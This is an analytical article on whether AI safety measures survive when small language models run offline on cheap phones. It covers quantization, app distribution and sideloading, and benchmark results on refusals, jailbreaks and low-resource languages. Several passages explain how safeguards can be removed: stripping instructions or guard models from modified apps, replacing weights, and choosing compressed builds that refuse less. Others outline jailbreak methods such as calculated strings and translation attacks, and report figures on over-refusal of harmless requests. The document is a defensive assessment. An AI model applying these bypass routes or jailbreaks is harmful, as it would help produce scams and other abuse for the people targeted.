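# Do AI safeguards hold on cheap phones with weakly regulated app stores?

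## How does an AI model come to run on a cheap phone, and what protects it there?

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the phone itself. Familiar chatbot apps instead send the user's words to a company's data centre, where a large model writes the answer, and the phone only displays it. Language models have now become small enough to run entirely on a good phone. Developers like this because private text stays on the device, the app works without a signal, and nobody has to pay for a server.

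A company that runs its model on its own servers can log requests, block an account, and replace a faulty version for everyone overnight, but it mostly loses those powers when the model is a file on somebody's phone. Protection against harmful use then depends on the model's training, the software around it, and the phone's operating system. Cheap phones can weaken all three because their small memory requires heavy compression of the model, security fixes may stop early, and owners may install apps that somebody other than the developer has altered.

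### Fitting a model into a phone's memory

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that calculates with them. Nearly all the parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the calculation affects another. Training sets the weights, and they contain whatever the model has learned, including its tendency to decline harmful requests. The program, called an inference engine, splits the user's text into tokens (pieces of words, averaging perhaps three quarters of an English word) and produces the answer one token at a time. The engine has to go through most of the weights again for each new token, so the phone needs them in RAM, its fast working memory, and not just in storage.

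How much RAM that takes is a one-line sum:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly release model weights at 16 bits each. At that size, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 GB (3 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte), which is all the memory many phones have and more than most cheap ones have. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model takes up about 1.7 GB.

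Quantization compresses the model from the larger figure to the smaller one by storing each weight with fewer bits. *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form. It divides the largest absolute value in a group of weights by 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of bits, to get a step size s. It then replaces each weight x with the whole number nearest to x/s. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run from −8 to 7. If the weight with the largest absolute value in a group is −0.40, the step is 0.05, so a weight of 0.13 becomes 3 and the engine later reads it back as 0.15. The extra half bit in "4.5" comes from the step sizes, which the file also has to store. One 16-bit step for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight.

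Rounding errors of this kind reduce quality, and they affect small models more than large ones. In Song and colleagues' tests on school arithmetic problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 60.8% right at 16 bits, 52.8% at about 4 bits and 46.5% at about 3. A model from the same family with 14 billion parameters stayed at 89% between 5 bits and 3. Phones usually run models at 4 to 6 bits because quality falls off below that range and the model no longer fits above it, according to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a set of measurements on Android. Developers can go lower with extra work. Google simulates the rounding during training and stores some parts of the model at only 2 bits, which brings the memory footprint of the phone-sized Gemma 4 E2B to 1 GB, according to Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*.

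However, the label "4-bit" covers compressed copies that can perform differently. *Mobile AI Factory* (Li, Deshpande et al., 2026) compressed the same weights to 4 bits with two common engines. On a task of sorting requests into 151 categories, a model with 360 million parameters scored 0.767 with one engine's method and 0.659 with the other's default. It therefore helps to call each compressed copy, made with a particular method and setting, a "build". Safety test results for one build may not hold for another, and separate experiments are needed to show whether compression weakens refusals as well as arithmetic.

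Running a model takes memory beyond what its weights occupy, because the engine also stores data for every token of the conversation so far. In Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, this data comes to 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, or about 115 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. A conversation of 4,000 tokens adds nearly half a gigabyte. A 3-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per weight thus needs somewhat more than 2 GB of free memory to hold a long conversation comfortably. Some engines use more because they keep duplicate copies in memory. On a Galaxy S23, Li and colleagues found that one engine's graphics-chip mode used a median of 2.8 times the size of the model file, and 8.1 times for the smallest model.

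### What a cheap phone can run in 2026

The cheapest phones have little memory to spare, though their prices are better documented than their memory sizes. TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*, citing the research arm of the mobile operators' association GSMA, gives the median price of an entry-level smartphone in low- and middle-income countries as $50 in 2023 and $54 in 2024. The GSMA reported in September 2026 that, at the end of 2025, an entry-level internet-enabled handset cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44% of an average month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Many people in Africa have no device that could run a language model of any size. According to GSMA findings that Semafor reported in 2025, 60% of the continent's mobile internet subscribers went online with 3G smartphones or feature phones.

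Published figures for phone memory disagree. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), a paper on small models for physics teaching in poorer regions, gives 2 to 6 GB for mainstream phones. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of language models for the Global South, uses 6 to 12 GB as typical. The lower range seems the better guide to the cheapest phones. Google's current assistant for Android Go, the light edition of Android for entry-level phones, is meant for devices with 2 GB or more. The budget phone in Li and colleagues' tests, a Redmi 9A, has 4 GB.

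This problem has eased over time for most phone hardware, but for memory it got worse in 2026 because AI data centres are buying up the supply. According to the GSMA, a memory chip cost more than twice as much in the first three months of 2026 as it had the previous summer, and the price rose another 80 to 90% by the middle of the year. This affects cheap phones most, because memory is most of what they cost to make. *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports estimates by the market research firm Omdia that memory accounted for more than 64% of component costs in phones under $99. Omdia expected shipments of phones under $400 to fall by more than 22% in 2026 while shipments of more expensive phones grew by 5.7%, and it named five large makers of budget phones that had already raised prices. CCS Insight expects the shortage to last until 2028, according to Mobile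 News' *Memory crunch set to wipe 12 per cent off smartphone shipments*.

Phone makers probably have a reason to limit memory in new budget phones, which would delay when these phones can run a useful model. People will probably also keep old phones longer or buy them second-hand, which the GSMA recommends as a remedy. A used flagship with 8 GB of memory can run a small model quite well, but it may no longer get security updates.

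Speed is a second limit. *Bridging the Digital Divide* suggests that about 10 tokens per second is enough for many uses. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, at 4-bit precision on the main processors of four phones. With the same engine, it produced 72 tokens per second on a OnePlus 15, a current flagship, 50 on a Galaxy S23, 48 on a OnePlus 8 Pro and 1.7 on the Redmi 9A. The Redmi processed the prompt at 3.3 tokens per second, so a 256-token prompt would delay the first word of the answer by more than a minute. A different engine generated text 3.4 times as fast on the Redmi, or about 6 tokens per second. The fastest combination of model and engine the team tried on that phone still took 10 seconds to complete a request with a 48-token answer.

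A larger model can still run slowly on a better chip. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-language model with 2.7 billion parameters. At 8 bits, it ran at 4.4 tokens per second on a mid-range Snapdragon 7s Gen 3, compared with 18 to 21 on two flagship chips. A 4-bit version would probably be faster, but perhaps still too slow for conversation.

*Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nigerian trial of an offline assistant for questions about pregnancy and newborn care. On a Samsung phone with 6 GB of memory, the app answered all nine test requests without a network, at a median of 22 tokens per second and 14.3 seconds per answer. The phone had only 1.4 to 2.1 GB free when each answer began. The team then tried the full workload on an emulated Android phone with 4 GB. The system shut down Gemma 4 E2B during start-up, at about 2.7 GB. The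 smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B loaded but had not finished its first full answer after ten minutes. Both results came after shorter compatibility checks had passed on the same class of emulated phone, so a developer's claim that a model "works on 4 GB" may not mean it can handle a full workload. An emulator is not a real phone, though, and a lighter engine might have done better. The team had a reason to want the larger model, because Gemma scored 3.89 on a scale of 0 to 4 for remembering what the user had said earlier in a conversation, while Qwen scored 2.18.

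Published memory requirements for particular models vary for the same reasons. The Decoder says 6 GB of RAM is enough for Gemma 4 E2B and 8 GB for the larger E4B, while InfoQ (2026) gives 8 and 12 GB. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes putting small models into a mobile game, also reserved E2B for phones with 8 GB and offered Qwen3 0.6B on phones with 2 GB or more, though its speed measurements come from a phone with 12 GB. Li and colleagues warn against relying on such tiers at all. Of the 364 combinations of phone, model and engine they tried, 76 failed to run, and the size of the weights explained fewer than half of those failures.

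A phone with 2 or 3 GB of memory can at best run a very small model slowly, for a narrow job such as sorting messages. A phone with 4 GB can load a model of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters, but its speed ranges from tolerable to useless depending on the chip. With 6 GB, models of about 2 billion parameters become practical if the build is good, and 8 GB leaves some memory to spare. On-device models are therefore feasible on older flagships and the upper part of the budget market, but mostly not yet on $50 phones.

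Even $50 phones have AI assistants. Abner Li's *Gemini Go rolling out to replace Google Assistant on Android Go phones* reports that Google began replacing the old voice assistant on Android Go phones with Gemini Go in June 2026. Android Central's *Some of the cheapest Android phones are finally joining the Gemini era* describes it as a native AI experience "right on your device", referring to the interface, which no longer needs a web browser. Neither article says where the model runs, but it is almost certainly on Google's servers. Google lists an internet connection as a requirement for using Gemini as a phone assistant, and a phone with 2 GB of memory could not hold a model able to read uploaded documents and find a restaurant with a car charger nearby. People with the cheapest phones therefore tend to get all of a server's safeguards, at least as long as they use the official app.

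### Three routes onto the phone

A model that does run locally gets there in one of three ways, and the way it arrives settles who can correct it later.

Google or the phone maker may supply the model as a system model, an on-device model that the operating system installs, updates and shares among apps. On Android the main example is Gemini Nano, which runs inside a system service called AICore. An app sends AICore text and gets a result back, but never holds the model's weights. AI Engineer's account of a 2026 talk by Google staff likens AICore to a managed cloud service on the phone, and says it picks the settings for the hardware, keeps each app's requests separate and does not retain them. Google's *Gemini Nano* adds that AICore keeps the model up to date. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, each app has a quota of requests, and only the app open on the screen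 may use the model. The same page makes developers solely responsible for the safety of their apps.

This route is almost unavailable on cheap phones. Google's list of supported devices is mostly flagships and folding phones, with a few upper-mid-range models from Poco, Realme and Vivo. It includes no phones from Samsung's cheaper Galaxy A line or Xiaomi's Redmi line, and none from Tecno, Itel or Infinix, the brands that the Chinese maker Transsion sells in much of Africa. Google's newest bundle of features, Gemini Intelligence, is more restrictive. It requires 12 GB of RAM and a flagship chip, along with five operating-system upgrades and six years of security updates, so the phones with the best-supervised models also get the longest support.

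The second route is an app that brings its own model, either bundled with it or downloaded on first launch. The developer chooses the model and the build, writes the instructions, and decides whether to add any filter. The Nigerian health assistant and the game in *Less Is More* both work this way. This route is getting easier. Li and colleagues' system takes a description of a task and a target phone, then automatically trains and compresses a model to suit. A larger AI guides the search for an accurate model within limits on speed, memory and energy. None of the system's ten test tasks checks whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests. That is unsurprising in a tool for building spam filters and calendar parsers, but it means nobody would notice if the model became less likely to refuse.

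Users can also download a model as a file and open it in a general-purpose app that runs whatever file it is given. Google offers such an app, AI Edge Gallery, for its Gemma models. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, copy and change its weights. Google distributes it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and also publishes uncompressed weights for people who want to make their own builds. A build may therefore come from someone with no connection to Google, and the app that runs it may come from a third source.

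### Packages, certificates and the people who answer for them

In each of these cases, the app reaches an Android phone as an APK, a single file that holds its code, images, settings and sometimes a model. The developer signs the APK with a secret key before release. At installation, Android uses the signing certificate included with the file to check which key signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. Android accepts an update only if it was signed with the same key.

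A valid signature does not prove that an app comes from its original developer, because anyone can create a signing key without an authority vouching for it. Somebody who alters an app breaks the original signature, but can then sign the altered file with their own key, and Android will treat it as a valid app from a different developer. Android will not accept it as an update to the original, but the phone's owner can install it as a new app in the original's place. An app that someone other than its developer has altered, re-signed and redistributed is called a modified app. The signature also covers only what is in the APK. If the app downloads its model after installation, it will detect a swapped or damaged model file only if the developer has built in a check.

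Sideloading means installing an app from outside an official store. Android permits it after a warning. People may sideload an app because it is missing from the store in their country, or because a friend can pass it on without using mobile data. Others use third-party stores, which the maker of the operating system does not run. These range from the stores of large phone makers to websites that offer modified apps. How much checking takes place depends partly on whether the phone is certified, meaning that Google has approved it to ship with Google's apps and security services. Certified phones get Google's scanning of installed apps, and the developer identity checks that Google has announced apply to them too. Uncertified phones run Android without these apps, services or checks.

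For the purposes of AI safeguards, an app ecosystem is weakly regulated when nobody with the power to remove an app reliably checks it or answers for it. This is not the same as being outside Google Play or in a poor country. The operator of a website that offers modified apps can delete a file at any time, but may check nothing and be impossible for a court to find. When people pass an APK from phone to phone on a memory card, nobody has the power to remove it. A phone maker's store, by contrast, is run by a registered company that can inspect apps, take them down and be held to account by a regulator. Whether that company does so well is an empirical question, as it is for Google and its own store.

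By this definition, weak regulation describes a channel for distributing apps and the law around it. Someone in Lagos with a cheap certified phone who installs apps only from the official store has the same gatekeeper as someone in Berlin with a flagship phone, while a teenager in Berlin who sideloads a modified app bypasses that gatekeeper. In some countries, a regulator can order a store to remove an app and get an answer, while in others the store has no office or legal representative to write to. Income is a poor proxy for that difference.

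### The safeguards and who controls them

Up to nine protections may apply before the user's words reach a model and after the answer leaves it. Built-in instructions are text that the app puts in front of the user's request, such as a direction to discuss only maternal health. A guard model is a second, smaller model that checks requests or replies and blocks harmful ones. App rules are ordinary code that sets age limits, blocks listed words or provides a button for reporting a bad answer.

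| Safeguard | Where it sits | Who can change it | Needs a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model's weights | The model's developer; for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy | No |
| Built-in instructions | In the app, or on the server for a cloud service | The app's developer; on the phone, also anyone who modifies the app, and often the user of a downloaded model | Not for an on-device model |
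| Guard model | In the app, in a system service or on a server | Whoever controls that software; a modifier can drop one that sits in the app | Only if it sits on a server |
| App rules | In the app's code | The app's developer or anyone who modifies the app | Mostly not |
| Operating-system services (permissions, quotas, isolation of requests) | In Android and its system services | Google and the phone maker; also an attacker who gains full control of the phone | Not to work, but to receive updates |
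| Request logs | On the provider's server | The provider | Yes |
| Rate limits | On the provider's server; for a system model, partly on the phone | The provider, or Google for a system model | Yes on a server, no on the phone |
| Account bans | In the provider's account system | The provider | Yes |
| Withdrawal of a faulty version | On the server, or through a store or system update | The provider decides; an on-device copy changes only if the phone fetches the update | Yes |

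Someone with the phone or the model file can change most of the safeguards that work offline. System services are the main exception. Users can't change safeguards that run on a server, but on-device models mostly lack these. A developer can try to restore one by having the app contact a server occasionally, but this sacrifices the offline use that made the local model attractive.

Memory also limits how much protection can be added on the phone itself. A guard model with 1 billion parameters at 4.5 bits per parameter takes another 0.56 GB, not counting working memory. The 6 GB phone in Okenla and colleagues' trial had 1.4 to 2.1 GB free, so the guard would take between a quarter and two fifths of the available memory.

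### One request, four paths

Suppose somebody asks an AI model for a text message that poses as a bank and frightens the reader into giving up their mobile-money PIN. Nobody seems to have tested the same request in all four arrangements, so we have to infer what would happen from how the systems are built.

A cloud app sends each request to the provider's server, linked to the user's account. The server adds its own instructions, may run a guard model, and passes the text to a large model with refusal training. If the model writes a scam message anyway, the provider still has a record. It can notice that one account has asked for forty variations, close the account, and correct the model for every user the same day. The user can't change any of these steps by altering the app on the phone, but can open a new account or switch to another service, which takes a little time.

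With a system model, the app passes the request to AICore, which checks that the app is open on the screen and within its quota. Gemini Nano then declines or complies, subject to any filtering that Google has built in or the app's developer has added. The request stays on the phone, so if the scam message comes out, Google has no record of it and the developer probably doesn't either. The user can reword a refused request as often as the quota allows. Google can still improve the model in a later version, and the user cannot easily replace it with a different one.

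Trained refusals are almost the only safeguard on a downloaded model. The user controls the app, can usually edit or delete the built-in instructions, and has a guard model only if they install one. Only the battery and the speed of the chip limit how many times the user can try. If one build refuses a request, the user can look for another build of the same model that doesn't. When the developer fixes a fault in a new version, the old file stays on the phone and still works.

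The effect of modifying an app depends on where the original kept its model. If the model was in the cloud, the modification can remove only the protections inside the app. The server still checks and logs the request, and it may reject an app whose signature it does not recognise. If the model was on the phone, whoever modified the app could have removed the instructions, word lists and guard model, and replaced the weights. Only the protections they left in would then apply to the scam message.

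The scammer in this example wants the safeguards gone, but many users of a modified app would have installed it to avoid a fee or because a relative sent it. Okenla and colleagues designed their assistant to tell a woman who describes severe bleeding to seek emergency care before anything else. A modified copy could lose that rule and still look the same on the screen.

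## How often do small models refuse harmful requests before they are compressed?

Current small models from the large developers rarely give harmful answers to plainly worded requests in English. They do so much more often when someone words the request to get around their training. Few tests cover the languages spoken where cheap phones sell. These results are the baseline for measuring how much compression weakens refusals.

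### How a model learns to refuse

A language model fresh from its basic training will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers usually add refusals in two stages, which Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, describe. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In preference optimization, it gets two answers to the same request and learns to favour the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

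loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A)/p(B)) − log(p₀(A)/p₀(B))])

Here A is a refusal and B is a harmful answer. Their probabilities are p(A) and p(B) under the model in training, and p₀(A) and p₀(B) under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in the relative probabilities of A and B affect the loss. If both answers were equally likely at first and the refusal is now ten times as likely as the harmful answer, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 with β at 0.1.

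Training therefore makes a refusal likely but does not guarantee it. Unusual wording, or a language that the training barely covered, can make the harmful answer likely again. Developers also use the same training method to make models more helpful, and pairs of answers that reward compliance can weaken refusals.

### What a refusal test measures

Researchers send a model a list of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another AI model, labels each answer. The attack success rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of requests. Some tests use plain requests, while others use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal training.

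A model that doesn't give a harmful answer may have refused, misunderstood the request, or rambled, so subtracting the attack success rate from 100% doesn't give the refusal rate. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) describes one system that gave harmful answers 1.3% of the time but explicitly refused only 8.7% of the time.

Weak models make this problem worse because their nonsense answers can be miscounted as either harmful or safe. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases will count nonsense as a successful attack. *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) switched to an AI judge for this reason, but that judge counted nonsense as harmless, which makes an incompetent model look safe. *LJ-Bench* (2026) checked for this in Gemma 2B, an older Google model. The model refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the attack, and when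 an attack succeeded, its answers were about as specific as those of larger models, so its low harm scores came mainly from real refusals.

A model could also score well by refusing everything, so good evaluations include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Among the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032), so a model that refuses more harmless requests is not necessarily safer.

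### Two broad evaluations from 2025

The larger of the two studies, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), tested 63 models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. It used 70 questions in 14 categories, asked both plainly and with seven kinds of jailbreak. Five of the jailbreaks add a string of characters calculated from the model's own weights. Of the other two, one uses templates written by people and the other rewords the question persuasively.

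Of the 63 models, 24 gave harmful answers to more than half of the plain requests, and 30 had an average attack success rate above 40% across all the methods. But these counts depend heavily on which models the team included. Six of the 24 are versions of a single model, TinyLlama, and none come from Google, Meta or Microsoft, whose models gave harmful answers to between 11.4% and 27.1% of plain requests.

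Even that range probably overstates the danger. Besides crimes, the questions cover political lobbying and government decisions, and nearly every model did badly on these two categories and on "economic harm". A model that answered all 15 questions in these three categories and refused everything else would score 21.4%, which is also Llama 3.2 1B's score.

Yi and colleagues tested the same model on plain requests from five other question sets, and it gave harmful answers to 2.0% of them. Their study covered 13 small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, and three larger ones with 7 or 8 billion. Ten of the 13 small models gave harmful answers to fewer than 15% of plain requests. The exceptions were MobiLlama at 21.0%, MobileLlama at 30.8% and TinyLlama at 63.8%.

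Yi and colleagues then tried five kinds of jailbreak: calculated strings, words disguised as pictures, nested fiction, automated rewriting, and translation into languages with little training data. Average success rates ranged from 7.4% for Llama 3.2 1B to 50.4% for Qwen2.5 3B, even though the Qwen model had the lowest rate of all on plain requests, at 0.8%. Testing with plain requests may therefore show what a casual user will see, but it doesn't reliably predict what a persistent user can get.

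The two teams reached different conclusions about defences. Wang and colleagues found that a filter for unnatural text stopped nearly all the calculated strings but did almost nothing against readable requests. Splitting words into different tokens brought the attack success rate below 30% for most models, but it also garbled ordinary requests. Reminding the model to behave responsibly lowered the average success rate by at most 10 percentage points, but it worked much better on models that already had good safety training.

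In Yi and colleagues' tests on four small models, a guard model cut the success rates of two jailbreaks to between 0 and 2%. This overstates the protection, because the guard, Llama Guard 3 8B, was also the judge and would tend to miss the same harmful content in both roles. It is also larger than any of the models it protected. The other defence, which sends several slightly altered copies of each prompt and combines the answers, left success rates of 0 to 20%. On a phone that needs ten seconds for one answer, the wait for several would be hard to tolerate.

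### Has the gap to large models narrowed?

The best recent comparison is *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same tests on more than 120 models. The table gives their scores out of 100, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Resistance to jailbreaks | Willingness to answer harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 97.7 | 45.6 | 69.7 |
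| Gemma 4 E4B | 98.1 | 52.9 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.4 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 94.8 | 54.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 96.3 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 85.2 | 98.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.6 | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.0 | 67.6 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.3 | 58.3 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.1 | 47.8 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 82.3 |

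For mostly plain requests, the gap between small and large models has nearly disappeared. Gemma 4 E2B, which fits on a phone with 6 GB of memory, scores as well as a model many times its size. The larger Qwen models scored lower because of two of the nine tests, which cover content moderation and toxic text. Qwen3.5 4B scored above 98 on the other seven.

Jailbreak results differ by model family. Gemma 4 E2B is 28 points behind the 31B version. Qwen3.5 4B nearly matches the 27B model, but the 2B version, a more realistic size for a budget phone, is 37 points behind. In the Llama family the order is reversed, and the smallest model does best. That may be partly because one of the three jailbreak tests hides requests in ciphers, which a model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to decode.

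The smallest Gemma and Qwen models also refuse about 30% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which gives ordinary users a reason to look for a version that refuses less often.

The newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cloud models in the comparison are cheaper versions from 2025, so these figures do not measure the gap to the best models of late 2026.

Smaller studies show that failure rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Gemma 3 1B failed on about 67% of 73 hostile prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 1.5B failed on one. But Wang and colleagues had found that the same DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to 27.1% of plain requests. Llama 3.2 1B ran out of time on 31 of the 73 prompts, so it is unknown whether it would have refused them.

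### Is the difference due to size or to safety training?

Yi and colleagues found a slight tendency for larger models to be safer, which was stronger under jailbreaks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but with only seven models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The individual results fit the trend poorly. Llama 3.2 3B had an attack success rate of 30.8%, while the larger Mistral 7B had 62.0%.

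Comparisons within a family are more informative. Deniz and colleagues treat the members of some families, including Gemma 3, as having the same later training and differing only in size. From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 27-billion-parameter version, the score for harmful requests fell from 93.8 to 92.7, and the jailbreak score fell from 53.5 to 48.0. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a larger model was sometimes worse. SmolLM gave harmful answers to 48.6% of plain requests at 135 million parameters and 71.4% at 1.7 billion, probably because the larger version was better at following instructions of any kind.

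Changing a model's training without changing its size has larger effects. In the same tests, MiniCPM 2B gave harmful answers to 18.6% of plain requests after supervised fine-tuning alone, and to 45.7% when preference optimization was added. The preference-trained models often declined at first and then complied. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one's answers, can have a similar effect. Yi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 5.9% on plain requests for Llama 3 8B and 47.4% for a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

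Training can also make a small model refuse more harmful requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B further training on multilingual refusals and harmless answers. Its attack success rate across many languages fell from 15.9% to 1.7%, and was 2.0% after preference optimization. Preference optimization seems to have harmed MiniCPM but did not do the same here, so what the preference pairs reward probably matters more than the method. However, the model's score on school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, which a developer might not accept.

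Safety training thus explains most of the variation in how often models refuse plain requests, at least above a few hundred million parameters. The Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 results suggest that size may still matter for recognising disguised requests. Neuwinger and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and repeating their experiment at 1, 2 and 4 billion would be useful.

### Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian, Swahili and Hausa

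Most safety training is in English. A 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that models produced unsafe answers about three times as often in languages with little training data. Recent results are less consistent. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models in 60 languages and found that attacks on Olmo 3.1 32B succeeded 0% of the time in English and 13.7% in translation, while attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 13.0% of the time in English and 5.3% in translation.

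The same study includes results in all five languages for two versions of Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. Apertus 8B is too large for most cheap phones, but it is closer to phone size than the other models the team compared.

| Language | Attack success, Apertus 8B | Attack success, Apertus v1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| Bengali | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Indonesian | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Swahili | 17.8% | 8.4% |
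| Hausa | 10.1% | 11.1% |

The newer version is much safer in Hindi and Indonesian, but not in Hausa. It also refused 26.7% of harmless requests in Hindi and none in Hausa, which suggests that whatever made it more cautious had little effect in Hausa. The team's own training experiments are somewhat encouraging, since models improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included.

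A model that understands a language poorly can appear to refuse harmful requests in it. Lemofouet and colleagues sent 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Qwen2.5 7B, and their judge counted every answer as a refusal. But the judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the Hausa text. It also scored only 25.6% for helpfulness on harmless questions. By contrast, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B never refused a prompt in Yoruba, another major Nigerian language. The two findings may still describe much the same behaviour, since one judge can count a muddled answer as a refusal when another would not. The Yoruba study recommends reporting how often a model understood the request, and warns that AI judges cannot yet replace native speakers.

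The problem persists in Hindi, which has far more training data. In *Lost in Translation?* (2026), three models rejected an average of 43.8% of harmful Hindi requests and gave harmful answers to 6.1%, while about half of the responses were neither. The smallest model of known size had 8 billion parameters. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labelled as not harmful, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model had either objected to the request's language or failed to produce a usable answer. Among models with 27 billion parameters or more, genuine refusals were the largest group in every language. Size therefore seems to matter more outside English, because a model has to understand a request to refuse it for the right reason.

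There is little evidence on models small enough to fit on a cheap phone. Yi and colleagues' translation attack succeeded 12.4% of the time on Llama 3.2 1B and 26.0% on Phi-3.5 mini, but these figures combine several languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) includes Gemma 3 4B in its tests of persuasive jailbreaks in Hindi and Bengali. There seem to be no published refusal rates in Indonesian, Swahili or Hausa for models of up to 4 billion parameters. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides labelled safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, including Swahili and Hausa, which could be used to test refusal in those two languages.

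## Does compressing a model weaken its refusals?

Compression can weaken a model's refusals, but the effect varies between compressed versions. Versions at 8 bits per weight usually refuse about as often as the original. At 4 bits, some refuse far less, many change little, and a few refuse more. Serious damage becomes common below 3 bits. Developers can't reliably predict which versions will refuse less from the number of bits or from scores on ordinary quality tests, so they have to test each one.

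### How rounding changes a weight

If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, 4-bit quantization can round them to sixteen levels, 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of −0.034. No weight in the group moves by more than 0.05.

One unusually large weight makes rounding less accurate for all the others in its group. If the highest weight in the group were 3.7, the levels would have to be 0.3 apart, and 0.234 would become 0.1. The error would be −0.134, about four times as large as before. Programs limit this error by rounding weights in small groups, each with its own levels.

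Each rounding error is small, but a model with 3 billion parameters has about 3 billion of them, and together they can change the model's reply when two openings are almost equally likely. If a reply has a 51% chance of opening with a refusal and a 49% chance of opening with an agreement, an engine that always picks the most likely token will refuse. If rounding shifts two percentage points from refusal to agreement, the engine will agree instead, and the rest of the reply will usually be consistent with that opening.

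### What GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ try to preserve

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used engine for running models on laptops and phones. The digit in a GGUF build's label, such as Q4_K_M, is the nominal number of bits per weight. llama.cpp rounds small blocks of weights separately and gives more bits to the parts of the model where rounding would most harm general ability, so the file is larger than the label suggests. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured two builds labelled "3-bit" and found that they stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight.

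AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) runs sample text through the model to find the weights that handle the strongest signals, then rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. GPTQ also uses sample text, but it rounds each layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. This keeps the layer's output on the sample text close to the original.

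None of these methods is designed to preserve refusals. AWQ and GPTQ preserve what the model needs to process the sample text, and ordinary prose contains few harmful requests. Kapelinski and Kreutz trained small models on planted private records, compressed them, and prompted them with the opening of each record. The Q4_K_M build reproduced 5.3% of the records, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds reproduced none. That loss is good for privacy, but rounding tuned to sample text might remove refusals in the same way. This is a guess, but it would fit the heavy losses of refusals in some AWQ and GPTQ builds.

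### Builds that pass quality tests but refuse less

Kadadekar (2026) reported those losses in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, which examined 51 combinations of model and format. The combinations cover six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and 45 are compressed builds with a less compressed baseline for comparison. Kadadekar measured each build's refusals of harmful requests and the quality of its ordinary answers, then looked for builds that would pass a quality check but fail a safety check.

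Nine builds kept their quality within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improved on it, while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. These nine included seven of the study's eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The largest drop was in a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its answers became more similar to the reference answers.

| Format | Compressed builds | Quality held, refusals fell by at least 10 points | Largest change in refusal rate, as an AI judge measured it | Builds that Kadadekar rejected |
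|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points | 1 |
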